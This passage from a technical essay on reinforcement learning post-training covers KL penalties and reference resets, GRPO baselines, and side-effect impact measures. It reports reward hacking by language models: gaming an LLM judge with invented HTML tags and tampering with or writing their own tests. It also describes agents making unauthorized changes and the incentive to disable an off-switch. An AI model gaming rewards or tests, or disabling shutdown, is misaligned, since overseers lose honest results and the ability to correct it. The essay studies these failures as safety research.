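On TL;DR, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with resets outperformed the 2.8-billion-parameter one trained with a fixed penalty. Resets did not help the larger Qwen model, which was already the strongest. On AlpacaFarm, resets gave no advantage, and at 3 billion parameters the fixed penalty scored 3.6 points higher. TR-DPO also did not repeat its earlier success, scoring slightly below ordinary DPO on TL;DR with both Pythia models and slightly above it with both Qwen models. Ackermann and colleagues suspect that resets help by steering training away from a reward model's errors, and DPO has no separate reward model.

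A third set of experiments, on the school maths problems of the GSM8K dataset, tested removing the penalty but not resets. When a program checked the answers, the 0.5-billion-parameter model got 52.1% right without a penalty and 44.2% with one, while the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored about 73% either way. In the other version, a small language model acted as judge, grading each reply with the correct answer in view. Training without any regularization cut the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 37.5% to 1.9%, while training with a fixed KL penalty raised it to 55.5%. Unregularized policies had learned to raise the judge's scores by adding surplus brackets and invented HTML tags.

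Ackermann and colleagues did not tune the penalty's strength for these maths runs, so the results may understate what a fixed reference can do. Even so, the difference between the two graders is large. Dropping the reference did little harm or even helped when the reward was hard to game, but it ruined the model when the reward was easy to game.

### Why a weaker penalty did not do the same

Ackermann and colleagues found that resetting the reference model worked better than lowering β in tests with the Pythia 1B model on TL;DR, although n rounds with resets should have the same optimum as one run at β/n. No fixed value of β matched the resets. Keeping the first reference and lowering the penalty in stages, to β/2, β/3 and so on, did better than a constant penalty but still worse than resetting. In one comparison, they set β to 0.3 with resets and 0.06 without, so the two runs should have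 matched after five rounds. The smaller reward model scored them about equally at that point, but the gold model scored the run with resets clearly higher.

The formula can't explain this gap, because two runs that reached the same optimal policy would produce the same replies and get the same gold score. The benefit must come from the path training takes before reaching that policy.

Ackermann and colleagues explain the effect of resets through the gradient, the direction of change in the policy's parameters that raises the reward fastest. Its size, or norm, measures how steeply the reward rises in that direction. After each reset, the norm jumped while the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the norm fell, and so did the reward model's errors on the policy's current replies. Training had settled on a flat part of the reward, where small changes to the policy hardly affect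 the score. The next round started there, and its penalty kept the policy near this region, where the reward model was fairly accurate. Lowering β while keeping the first model as the reference does not have this effect.

This also affects when to reset the reference model. Liu and colleagues reset it when progress stalled. Ackermann and colleagues deliberately trained past that point because the norm falls mainly after the reward has levelled off. Longer rounds generally worked better but took more computation.

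Their theory gives a reason to prefer flat regions. If two nearly identical answers get very different scores, for instance because an odd format in one confuses the judge, at least one score is probably wrong, since real quality seldom changes so abruptly. They prove a version of this for policies that choose from a continuous range of actions, assuming that true quality changes gradually. Text is discrete, and changing one digit can make a correct maths answer wrong, so the support for language models is mainly experimental.

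If flatness is what helps, developers can aim for it directly and do without a reference model. Gradient regularization replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on steepness:

$$\max_\phi\; J(\phi)-\gamma\,\big\|\nabla_\phi J(\phi)\big\|^2$$

where φ stands for the model's parameters, J is the average proxy reward and γ sets the strength. In practice, the program computes the gradient, shifts the parameters slightly along it, computes the gradient again, and uses the difference to steer towards flatter ground. In one maths experiment this lengthened each update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which hardly mattered because generating the replies took 7.4 seconds.

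The gradient-norm penalty beat both the fixed penalty and resets at all three sizes in the main AlpacaFarm comparison, and it reached 67.8% on GSM8K with the model judge. It has no reference to move, so nothing can erode as it does in the two-reply example, but it also doesn't limit how far the policy goes from the model that people originally examined. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that a proxy reward could be flat and wrong in some region, where a low gradient norm would be misleading and the method could cause reward hacking. They didn't see this happen. The 1-point error in the two-reply example might be such a case if the reward model makes the same mistake about every wording of the bad reply.

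### When refreshing hides the drift

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a guide based on runs with one or a few GPUs, lists "reference drift" among the common failures. The task reward climbs steadily, the KL divergence from the reference climbs without limit, and scores on a held-out test fall, typically between steps 100 and 300. Verma attributes this to a penalty that is too weak and recommends a β of at least 0.001, ten times what Liu and colleagues used, although the right value depends on the scale of the reward.

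In the guide's summary, Verma lists refreshing the reference about every 100 steps as a fix, but warns in the main text that this is safe only for algorithms designed around a moving reference, because refreshing changes what the KL divergence measures. If the reference is meant to preserve the original model's abilities, Verma advises keeping it fixed and either strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

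The warning fits the table above, because resetting the reference model returns the KL divergence to zero whether or not it fixes the underlying problem. That erases any rise in KL, which is one of the few signs of drift that can be detected without an outside judge. Liu and colleagues recommend resets especially after KL spikes or validation scores fall. The fall in scores is still visible after a reset, but the KL spike is not.

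Verma's entry describes a pattern without a controlled comparison, so it can't refute Ackermann and colleagues. Their own reruns come closer to a test. They repeated the whole AlpacaFarm procedure three times at 1.5 billion parameters, each time with a new starting model and reward model. Resets lost to the fixed penalty twice (22.3% to 25.1% and 27.1% to 27.6%) and won once (42.4% to 38.5%), with the most accurate of the three reward models. Three runs are few, and the starting models also differed, but this is the pattern to expect if resets compound a reward model's errors along with its knowledge.

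In a starker case from image generation, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw legible text, with a text-recognition program supplying the reward. When the reference followed the model quickly, training went faster, but the divergence from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed into plain text on flat backgrounds, which still scored well because the reward measured only legibility. The reference could no longer penalize the missing scenery because it had already lost the scenery too.

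Zhu and colleagues made the moving reference update more slowly and added a second penalty for departing from the original model. Their version scored 0.92 for legibility. It scored 0.87 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences, the same as before training. DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference, scored 0.97 for legibility but −0.81 on ImageReward. The two methods differ in other ways, so the second penalty may not account for the whole difference in scores.

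The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Moving the reference assumes that the reward model is still accurate near the new one. That is often a reasonable assumption when a program checks maths answers, but a risky one when a learned model judges style or helpfulness. Even checkable rewards have gaps. In the third run of Liu and colleagues, the model began repeating its answers without stopping, and they had to add a penalty for replies that did not end properly.

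### From one model to the next

The reference can also be reset between models. Lambert notes that it can be a checkpoint from earlier reinforcement learning. If a company uses each release as the reference for training the next, each release counts as one round in the derivation above, and the rounds are spread over years.

A new reference model can inherit an older model's behavior through training data, even if it doesn't inherit its parameters. Developers often fine-tune a new model on replies written by an older one and then use the result as the reference. The Nvidia experiments started from a small Qwen model that had been trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained with reinforcement learning. The penalty therefore kept the policy close to behavior that earlier reinforcement learning had already shaped.

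A small, persistent bias could grow a lot along such a chain. Suppose a model flatters in 10% of its replies, every generation's reward model overrates flattery by 0.2 points, and β is 1. The first new generation flatters in 12% of its replies, a KL divergence of about 0.002 nats from the original model, which nobody would notice. The tenth generation flatters in 45%.

This follows from arithmetic rather than observation. Each experiment in this section follows a model through training on a particular set of tasks, and none measures a habit across successive released models. The eight runs at Nvidia come closest to such a series, but Liu and colleagues tracked test scores, response length and similar statistics, and did not look for inherited biases. Companies also change their data, reward models and instructions between releases, which could interrupt or speed up a bias's growth. The mechanism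 is plausible, but the size of its effect in practice is unknown.

### Anchoring a reference that moves

Developers can let the reference move and still limit the total distance by adding a second penalty, with strength β₀, against the first model:

$$\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{n-1})-\beta_0\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

After many rounds the policy stops changing. It then equals its own recent reference, so the penalty for moving away from that reference is zero, and only the penalty for moving away from the first model balances the reward. The limit is therefore the optimum of a single run against the first model with penalty β₀, however many resets there are. The moving reference affects only how quickly the policy gets there. In the two-reply example, with β = 1 and β₀ = 0.5, the probability of the bad reply never rises above 6.9%. But β₀ also limits useful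 changes, which is the complaint that led developers to move the reference.

Zhu and colleagues use this arrangement, but not every method does. *SIFR* (2026), a method for flow models (a family that includes many image generators), uses a trailing average as its reference and strengthens the penalty whenever the drift in a round exceeds a budget. The budget is constant, but it applies to each round separately, so it does not cap the total drift across rounds. *SIFR* also offers a frozen reference with its own budget, but this option is off by default.

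KL divergence misses harmful changes that need only a few unlikely words, so a cumulative limit also needs tests that are independent of the reward. Comparing each new reference with the first model on these tests, as well as with the previous one, would expose slow decline. But tests can easily lose their independence. For example, Liu and colleagues chose when to reset by watching a validation set that included parts of their final benchmarks, so those benchmarks are a weaker check on the resets than questions not used during training.

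Each reset takes the policy further from the replies that the reward model learned from. Developers can address this by collecting new comparisons of the current policy's replies and retraining the reward model before the next round. In the two-reply example, if the retrained model scores the bad reply 1 point lower than the good one, the second round takes it from 2.7% back to 1%. Even imperfect retraining helps, because the rewards of successive rounds add up. Ten rounds with one reward model multiply its error by ten, while ten reward models with independent errors of similar size typically produce a total only about three times as large as one error. The errors won't be independent, however, if each new group of annotators shares the last group's weakness for confident answers. Collecting the comparisons is also expensive, so many developers rely on the KL penalty instead.

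## The group average as a baseline in reinforcement learning

The reference models in the last two sections limit how far a policy moves. Reinforcement learning also has a reference point, the baseline, that determines which replies training encourages. After the model writes a reply y and earns a reward r(y), training makes that reply more likely if the reward is above the baseline b and less likely if it is below. The difference, r(y) − b, is the reply's advantage. On average, the model's parameters θ move in the direction

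$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[(r(y)-b)\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big]$$

where the last factor is the direction that raises the probability of y fastest. This is the policy gradient. If b does not depend on the reply, it has no effect on the average, because the probabilities of all replies always add up to one:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[b\,\nabla_\theta\ln\pi_\theta(y)\big]=b\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_\theta(y)}$$
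$$=b\,\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y)=b\,\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

A developer could therefore change b at every step without changing the expected update. The baseline is used to reduce noise. If two replies score 100 and 101, training without a baseline strongly encourages whichever one is sampled, and the small difference between them emerges only over many samples. With a baseline of 100.5, the better reply becomes more likely and the worse one less likely from the start. So a reference point can move constantly without doing harm, as long as its movement doesn't depend on the reply being scored.

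Older algorithms train a second model to predict the expected reward and use the prediction as the baseline. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, this is expensive for language models. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), the algorithm that Ackermann and colleagues used, avoids the cost because its baseline is simply the mean reward of the G replies in a group. It also divides by the group's standard deviation:

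$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The group mean includes the reply's own reward, so it is not quite independent of the reply. This changes only the size of the update, because in a group of G replies, subtracting the group mean gives (G − 1)/G times the result of subtracting the mean of the other replies, which is independent. Dividing by the group's standard deviation has a larger effect. For right-or-wrong rewards and large groups, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that training then maximizes 2 arcsin √p instead of the success rate p. An extra percentage point of success counts about five times as much when p is near 1% as when it is near 50%.

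### Eight replies that all cheat

Suppose a model writes eight replies to a coding task, all eight cheat by tampering with the tests, and a reliable checker gives each a reward of −1. The mean is also −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards. Any update from this group comes only from the KL penalty, if there is one.

Now suppose one of the eight cheats scores −0.99 instead of −1. The mean is −0.99875 and the standard deviation is about 0.0033, so this reply gets an advantage of 0.00875/0.0033, or about 2.65, and the other seven get about −0.38 each. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get 2.47 instead of 2.65.) A gap of 0.001 would give the same advantages, because the size of the gap cancels out unless it is about as small as the constant that programs add to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. An honest, correct reply with a reward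 of 1 among seven cheats would also get 2.65, so GRPO reinforces the mildest cheat just as strongly.

Such small gaps can easily arise when the reward has several parts. *EFRame* (2025) warns that if all the replies in a group are right or all are wrong, side rewards for length or format determine the advantages, and training may reward a wrong answer for being short. Standardization also limits the effect of a larger penalty for cheating. *TAP* (2026) shows that as the penalty grows, the advantage of a single violation approaches a floor of −√(G − 1), which is −2.65 in a group of eight.

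Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed a variant called Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), which removes two divisions from GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to prompts that are very easy or very hard. Dividing by the length of each reply spreads the penalty for a wrong answer over more words when the answer is long, so training favours long wrong answers over short ones. When they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, GRPO's replies kept getting longer after the reward had begun to level off, while Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter. In the eight-reply example, Dr. GRPO cuts the mildest cheat's advantage from 2.65 to about 0.009, which is still positive, and eight equal cheats still get an advantage of zero.

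The choice of normalization has often made little difference to accuracy. Mistral's report on its reasoning model, *Magistral* (2025), compared normalizing over a group, normalizing over a minibatch of prompts, and not normalizing, and found no significant difference. In a small test with a 1-billion-parameter model, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that Dr. GRPO beat standard GRPO by 0.3 and 1.8 percentage points in two runs, about as much as the results varied between runs. Neither result shows whether standardization reinforces mild cheating.

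### How often groups are uniform

If a model cheats with probability p, and the checker gives all cheats one reward and all honest replies another, the chance that a group is uniform is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

When a model cheats 90% of the time, about 43% of groups of eight replies contain only cheats. This does not in itself bias training, because the mixed groups still give the right update on average if the method doesn't divide by the standard deviation. At 99.9% cheating, though, 99.2% of groups contain only cheats, so the model rarely has an honest reply to learn from. This is a form of renormalization, because the cheats set the average, and when every reply in a group cheats, none scores above or below it.

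Nie, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the problem in *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO*, using a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model and school maths problems. In one logged run with four replies per problem, 69% of groups were either all right or all wrong, mostly all wrong. They replaced the group mean with a fixed reference, so that every right answer got an advantage of +1 and every wrong one −1. Accuracy averaged 73.8%, compared with 28.4% for the standardized group mean and 25.5% before training. With eight replies per problem, the gap was smaller, with 85.8% for the fixed reference and 81.7% for the standardized group mean.

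The proof above shows that a fixed baseline and a group mean optimize the same objective before standardization, so the gap must come from the standardization, the noise or the size of the updates. Nie and colleagues attribute it to the number of groups that provide any signal, which fits the large improvement when group size doubled. Uniform groups might also explain why GRPO training produced no learning with 30 prompts but worked with 1,000 in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), though that paper did not count them.

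### Cheating that the checker misses

Comparing replies with the group average can also penalize honest ones. Suppose seven honest attempts fail and score 0, while one cheat fools the checker into giving it a high score. The cheat's advantage is 2.65, and each honest reply's is −0.38. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *STAR-GRPO* that discounting the cheat after the advantages are computed leaves the honest replies' negative advantages in place. Their method scores each reply in two ways and, if the scores disagree, gives the reply less weight before computing the group average. In a test on a 4-billion-parameter model that answered medical questions, the average score from an independent judge rose from 0.271 with GRPO to 0.317. The share of grading criteria that only the training grader marked as met fell from 24.6% to 22.0%.

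*Audit Where Hacks Pay*, by Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), tracked how cheating spread as a 4-billion-parameter model was trained on programming problems, with 16 replies to each. The model could cheat by writing its own test function, which the grader then ran. It cheated in 24% of its replies at the start of training, and without further checks this rose to 53% within 40 steps. A stronger checker could catch the cheats, but Li and colleagues assumed that developers could run it on only some of the replies.

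How often the model cheated depended heavily on the reward for a caught cheat. A passing reply earned 3.5 and an ordinary failure 0.5. If a caught cheat also earned 0.5, every reply in a group of cheats and failures got the same reward, so training did nothing to discourage the cheats. A reward of −2.5 is as far below an ordinary failure as a pass is above it, so it exactly reversed the advantages the group would have had if the cheats had passed. Li and colleagues used the stronger checker on the eight groups with the fewest passing replies at each step. Late in training, the model still cheated 46% of the time when caught cheats earned 0.5, but only 0.04% of the time when they earned −2.5.

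They chose groups with few passes because an undetected cheat gains most there. Its advantage is 3.75 if it is the only pass among 16 replies, but 0.25 if it is one of 15 passes. Under the lighter penalty, cheating spread into groups where most replies passed, and these groups' share of all cheats rose from about half to over 80%. By then, the groups with few passes contained no more cheats than randomly chosen groups. Even the harsher reward gives zero advantages if all 16 replies cheat and the checker catches them all. The experiments were also too short to show whether cheating would return later.

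Larger groups are less often uniform, but *SimHack* (2026) found that sampling more replies per prompt can make cheating start sooner. This is probably because the model is more likely to produce a rare cheat, which training then reinforces.

### When the reward is itself a comparison

Some rewards are comparisons by design. In self-play, a model earns its reward by beating an opponent, often an earlier version of itself. A simple version for a language model works like this:

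1. The developer freezes a copy of the current model as the opponent.
2. Both models reply to the same prompt.
3. A judge picks the better reply, and the model in training gets 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
4. The policy gradient makes winning replies more likely.
5. After a set number of steps, the current model becomes the new opponent, and the process repeats.

When the reward is a win or a loss, the opponent's quality affects how much more a better reply earns. If the reward were instead the difference between two quality scores, the opponent's score would be an ordinary baseline and would cancel out. Suppose a reply that leads its opponent by d points of quality wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)). Against an opponent of quality 0, replies of quality 2 and 4 win 88% and 98% of the time, so the better reply earns little extra. Against an opponent of quality 3, they win 27% and 73% of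 the time. Replacing the opponent with a stronger one as the model improves therefore keeps the reward informative. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, learned partly by playing earlier versions of itself, and the rules of Go determined who won each game.

A fallible judge makes self-play riskier. If the judge favours confident replies, a model playing its own latest version always gains by sounding more confident than before, whereas a model that already beats a fixed opponent almost every time gains little from doing so. The judge's preferences may also be circular, with style A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A model could then beat its predecessor in every round and end up where it started. Drawing opponents at random from a pool of earlier versions, as AlphaGo's developers did, makes this less likely but does not correct the judge's preferences.

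The reward itself can also compare replies within a group. For example, developers who want varied answers sometimes give each reply a bonus for differing from the others. Each reply then affects the others' rewards, so the mean of those rewards is no longer independent of it and the proof fails. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves that GRPO without the division by the standard deviation then trains the model to make each reply outscore the rest of its group. To raise the group's total reward, training should give a reply's effect on the others' rewards a weight of +1, but GRPO gives it −1/(G − 1), where G is the number of replies in the group. In a group of two, both replies get the same bonus for differing, so the bonus cancels out.

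They tested this by training a 9-billion-parameter model to reproduce the spread of people's answers to opinion surveys. With two replies per question, GRPO settled on the majority answer, and the squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A corrected method, Team-GRPO, credits each reply with the change it makes to the group's average reward, and reduced the error to 0.08. This kind of correction can't help if the reward is each reply's win rate against the rest of its group, because the total number of wins is fixed, so the average reward can't rise.

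### Remedies

One remedy is to keep the baseline from falling below an absolute standard. In *CoRPO*, Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use the group mean or a fixed threshold for correctness, whichever is higher, so a wrong answer never gets a positive advantage, even if the rest of its group is worse. They trained 8-billion-parameter models to rate pairs of answers to maths or coding problems. Models trained this way on code did better on maths than those trained on code with GRPO, and models trained this way on maths did better on code than their GRPO counterparts.

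Developers can also take a baseline from many prompts at once, as *REINFORCE++* (2025) does. If rewards across a large batch average 0.5, each of the eight equal cheats has an advantage of −1.5 before scaling. The table compares these methods on the eight-reply example, with a CoRPO threshold of 0:

| Method | Eight equal cheats | Mildest cheat | Other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
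| Dr. GRPO | 0 | +0.009 | −0.001 |
| CoRPO | −1 | −0.99 | −1 |
| Batch average of 0.5 | −1.5 | −1.49 | −1.5 |

A batch average still falls if cheating spreads to most prompts. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a running average for each prompt, calculated before the current update. A sudden switch to cheating would show up against this average, but if the cheating continued, the average would fall towards −1 and the advantages would return to zero.

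Another option is to apply penalties outside the normalization, for example by subtracting a fixed amount from every cheat's advantage. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues tested a partial version in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026). They standardize violations separately from the reward, and increase the weight on a type of violation for as long as its overall rate exceeds a fixed limit, such as 1%. This kept models within their limits more reliably in a grid game, a driving benchmark and a maths task. But the method still compares violations within each group, so the penalty gives no signal when every reply in a group commits the same violation. Ordinary penalties inside the reward can work while groups still contain both cheating and honest replies. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), flat penalties for detected cheating brought the cheating rate below 20%, and the model's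 real performance kept improving.

An absolute penalty is less useful once a model cheats every time, because every reply then gets the same penalty, which averages out just as a constant baseline does. Training needs an example of something better, which developers could supply by adding a known good reply to the group. If that reply got a reward of 1 and eight cheating replies got −1 each, its advantage would be 2.83 and theirs would be −0.35 each. The model did not write the added reply, however, so the proof above doesn't cover it, and the algorithm would have to correct for how unlikely the model was to produce it.

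*Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) tested the opposite case by adding artificial failures to groups in which every answer was correct. Adding more failures increased the advantages of the correct answers, but larger advantages did not lead to better performance. This is a reason not to assume that a larger advantage is better, though it doesn't show whether adding good replies helps when every reply in a group cheats.

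## What an impact measure compares the world with

The KL penalty and the group average compare a model's replies with other replies. An impact measure compares the world with another possible state of the world, and penalizes an agent for side effects, which are changes its task doesn't require. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an agent that has to carry a box across a room and breaks a vase in its path. The designer could add a penalty for broken vases, but nobody can list everything in the room that the agent should leave alone.

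Today's agents still have side effects. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal, the agent also made a change the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when the user had only asked for a reply to a customer. The figure was 4.1% without the ambiguous tasks, in which any change made before asking the user for clarification counted as unauthorized.

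An impact measure is meant to discourage side effects without a list of them. At each step t the agent is in state s_t, takes action a_t and earns a task reward r. The penalty is subtracted from that reward:

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here s′ is the baseline state, d measures how far the actual state deviates from it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Deviations are penalized rather than banned because some tasks need irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable β, the reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the small gain from a shortcut through the vase doesn't outweigh the penalty for breaking it.

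The designer chooses the baseline and the deviation measure separately, and Krakovna and colleagues showed that each choice can go wrong in its own way. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, add that the agent needs a world model accurate enough to predict what its actions will change.

### Three baselines

Let I(s) be the state that follows s if the agent does nothing for one step, and Iᵗ(s) the state after t such steps. If chance plays a part, these are probability distributions over states. The three main baselines are:

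| Baseline | State at time t | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | s′_t = s₀ | The world as it was when the agent began |
| Inaction | s′_t = Iᵗ(s₀) | The world now, had the agent never acted |
| Stepwise inaction | s′_t = I(s_{t−1}) | The world now, had the agent skipped only its last action |

Suppose an agent starts work at 12:00 in a room with a clock, paints a wall at 12:01, and tidies a shelf at 12:05. The starting-state baseline is the room at 12:00 with the wall unpainted, so the penalty includes the movement of the clock's hands. The inaction baseline is the room at 12:05 with the wall unpainted. The stepwise baseline is the room at 12:05 with the wall painted, so it differs from the actual room only in the shelf.

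*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the stepwise baseline and explained what each baseline assumes. The starting state is a sensible baseline if people have already arranged the world as they want it. The inaction baseline assumes that the processes under way at the start will produce what people want. The stepwise baseline assumes that people and processes keep adjusting to what the agent does.

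The agent cannot change the starting state or the inaction baseline, because neither depends on its actions. But the stepwise baseline includes the effects of everything the agent did before its last action, much as a reference model reset after every update would include all the earlier updates.

"Doing nothing" also needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues define it as a special action with the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed in 2017 comparing the world with one in which nobody ever turned the system on.

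### Two measures of deviation

A simple deviation measure is how hard it has become to get back to the baseline state. The reachability of state y from state x is

$$R(x;y)=\max_\pi\,\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_\pi(x;y)}\big]$$

where N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γ is a discount factor of at most 1. If γ is 1, R is simply the best available chance of ever reaching y. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away has a reachability of 0.99 and a state two steps away 0.9801, so even reversible moves cost a little. The unreachability penalty is 1 minus the reachability of the baseline state. Its weakness is that it reaches its maximum as soon as the agent does anything irreversible, so after breaking one vase the agent has no reason to spare the rest.

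Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed instead, is the average loss of reachability over all states in the set S of possible states:

$$d_{RR}(s_t;s'_t)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\max\big(R(s'_t;s)-R(s_t;s),\,0\big)$$

A room with three vases, each intact or broken, has eight possible states. From the baseline, with all three intact, the agent could reach all eight. After it breaks one vase, it can reach only the four states in which that vase is broken. With γ at 1, the penalty is 4/8, or 0.5. It rises to 0.75 after a second vase and 0.875 after a third, while the unreachability penalty is 1 in all three cases.

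Attainable utility preservation (AUP), from Turner and colleagues, asks how an action changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions R₁, …, R_n, which can be random. For each one, Q_i(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect if it took action a in state s and then did as well as possible at that goal. With ∅ for doing nothing, the agent's reward becomes

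$$R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i |Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, worth 10, 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing now, and 10, 3 and 5 if it pushes a crate into a corner. The changes are 0, 3 and 1. They total 4, which is a fifth of the original 20, so with λ at 0.67 the push costs about 0.13 points of reward. The formula already contains a stepwise baseline, because it compares each action with doing nothing at that step.

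AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses, while relative reachability penalizes only losses. Turner and colleagues included gains with shutdown in mind. If people are about to switch an agent off, doing nothing leaves it unable to pursue any goal, while disabling the switch leaves it able to pursue all of them. A measure that counts only losses does not penalize disabling the switch, but one that also counts gains penalizes it heavily. Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains can also hold an agent back from changes that people want.

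### The sushi and the vase

Two small conveyor-belt worlds from Krakovna and colleagues show how a baseline can create bad behaviour that the task reward never asked for.

In the first, a dish of sushi moves one square along a belt after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for reaching a goal square. It can take a route that avoids the dish or an equally short one through the dish's square, which pushes the sushi off the belt. With a starting-state baseline, the agent compares the world with one in which the sushi is uneaten. Once the person eats it, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi, and the relative reachability penalty rises. The agent prevents this by pushing the dish off the belt, which deprives the person of the meal. This is interference, in which an agent stops changes that it didn't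 cause and that people may want.

The inaction baseline removes the incentive. The person would have eaten the sushi even if the agent had never acted, so the meal is part of the baseline and adds no penalty.

In the second world the belt carries a vase, which breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The inaction baseline now causes trouble:

1. The agent takes the vase off the belt and collects the 50 points.
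2. In the baseline world, where the agent never acted, the vase reaches the end and breaks.
3. The actual world has an intact vase, so it differs from the baseline, and the agent incurs a penalty at every step for as long as the difference lasts.
4. The agent puts the vase back on the belt. The vase breaks, the two worlds match again and the penalty stops.

This is called offsetting. Suppose the agent rescues the vase on step 2 of a 20-step episode and loses 1 point for each later step on which the vase is intact. If it leaves the vase safe, it loses 18 points and ends with 32. If it puts the vase back so that it breaks three steps later, it loses only 3 points and ends with 47. Undoing the rescue raises the agent's total because it keeps the reward it already received for the rescue.

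With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, in the same step as the reward. If it then does nothing, the actual and baseline states are identical, so the penalty is zero. The sushi dish's movement adds no penalty either, because at each step the dish would have moved without the agent.

One repair is still necessary. Just after the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is intact, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Designers therefore use inaction rollouts, which predict what would happen if the agent did nothing from now on, starting once from the actual state and once from the baseline state. Only the first of these futures contains a broken vase, so the penalty arrives when the agent puts the vase down. Krakovna and colleagues replace the value V of a state with an average over the whole rollout:

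$$RV(s)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k\,V\big(I^k(s)\big)$$

Turner and colleagues compare the two rollouts at a single later step, which is easier to compute but misses anything that happens after it.

### The gridworld experiments

The early tests used gridworlds, small worlds of squares in which an agent moves up, down, left or right or stays put. Krakovna and colleagues trained agents on the sushi and vase worlds and on a third, Box, in which the quickest route to the goal pushes a box into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it. They combined each baseline with unreachability, relative reachability and attainable utility, and averaged the results over 20 runs. A hidden score gave 1 for the desired behaviour and 0 for the bad one. The results for relative reachability with a discount factor of 0.99 were:

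| World | No penalty | Starting state | Inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | 0.8 | 0 | near 1 | near 1 |
| Vase | 0.98 | near 1 | 0 | near 1 |
| Box | 0 | near 1 | near 1 | near 1 |

Without a penalty, the agent did well on Sushi and Vase, so the penalties caused the interference and the offsetting. Unreachability scored 0 on Box with every baseline, because moving the box in any direction is irreversible and brings the maximum penalty. Offsetting on Vase also depended on the choice of measure. Relative reachability with γ at 1 and only losses counted did not lead to offsetting, even with the inaction baseline, because taking the vase off the belt is reversible and so left no penalty to offset.

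These scores somewhat overstate how well the penalties work, because Krakovna and colleagues chose the β that gave the best hidden score for each penalty in each world. A designer would not normally know that score.

Turner and colleagues compared seven agents in five gridworlds. The agents had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person who paces back and forth, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, and stopping a pallet on its way to a person. Each AUP agent had 30 random auxiliary reward functions. The table shows which agents achieved the best outcome:

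| Agent | Crate | Person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, stepwise, with rollouts | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| AUP, stepwise, without rollouts | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| AUP, starting state | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| AUP, inaction | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |
| AUP, losses only | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Relative reachability, inaction | yes | yes | no | no | yes |
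| No penalty | no | no | no | yes | yes |

The off-switch example shows why rollouts matter. The agent has two steps in which to disable the switch before the episode ends. Without a rollout, AUP compares disabling it now with waiting one step, after which the agent could still disable it. For an auxiliary goal that gives 1 point per step for staying on, with a discount factor of 0.996, these two options differ by 1 point. The difference between staying on and actually being shut down is 250 points.

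Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests too if it used a stepwise baseline and counted gains. If so, AUP passed more because of those two choices than because of its auxiliary goals. Five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate, so the goals did not need to contain any information about the right behaviour. But each world had only a few dozen states and one side effect to avoid, and the agents with rollouts had perfect models of their worlds.

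### Defining interference, and larger worlds

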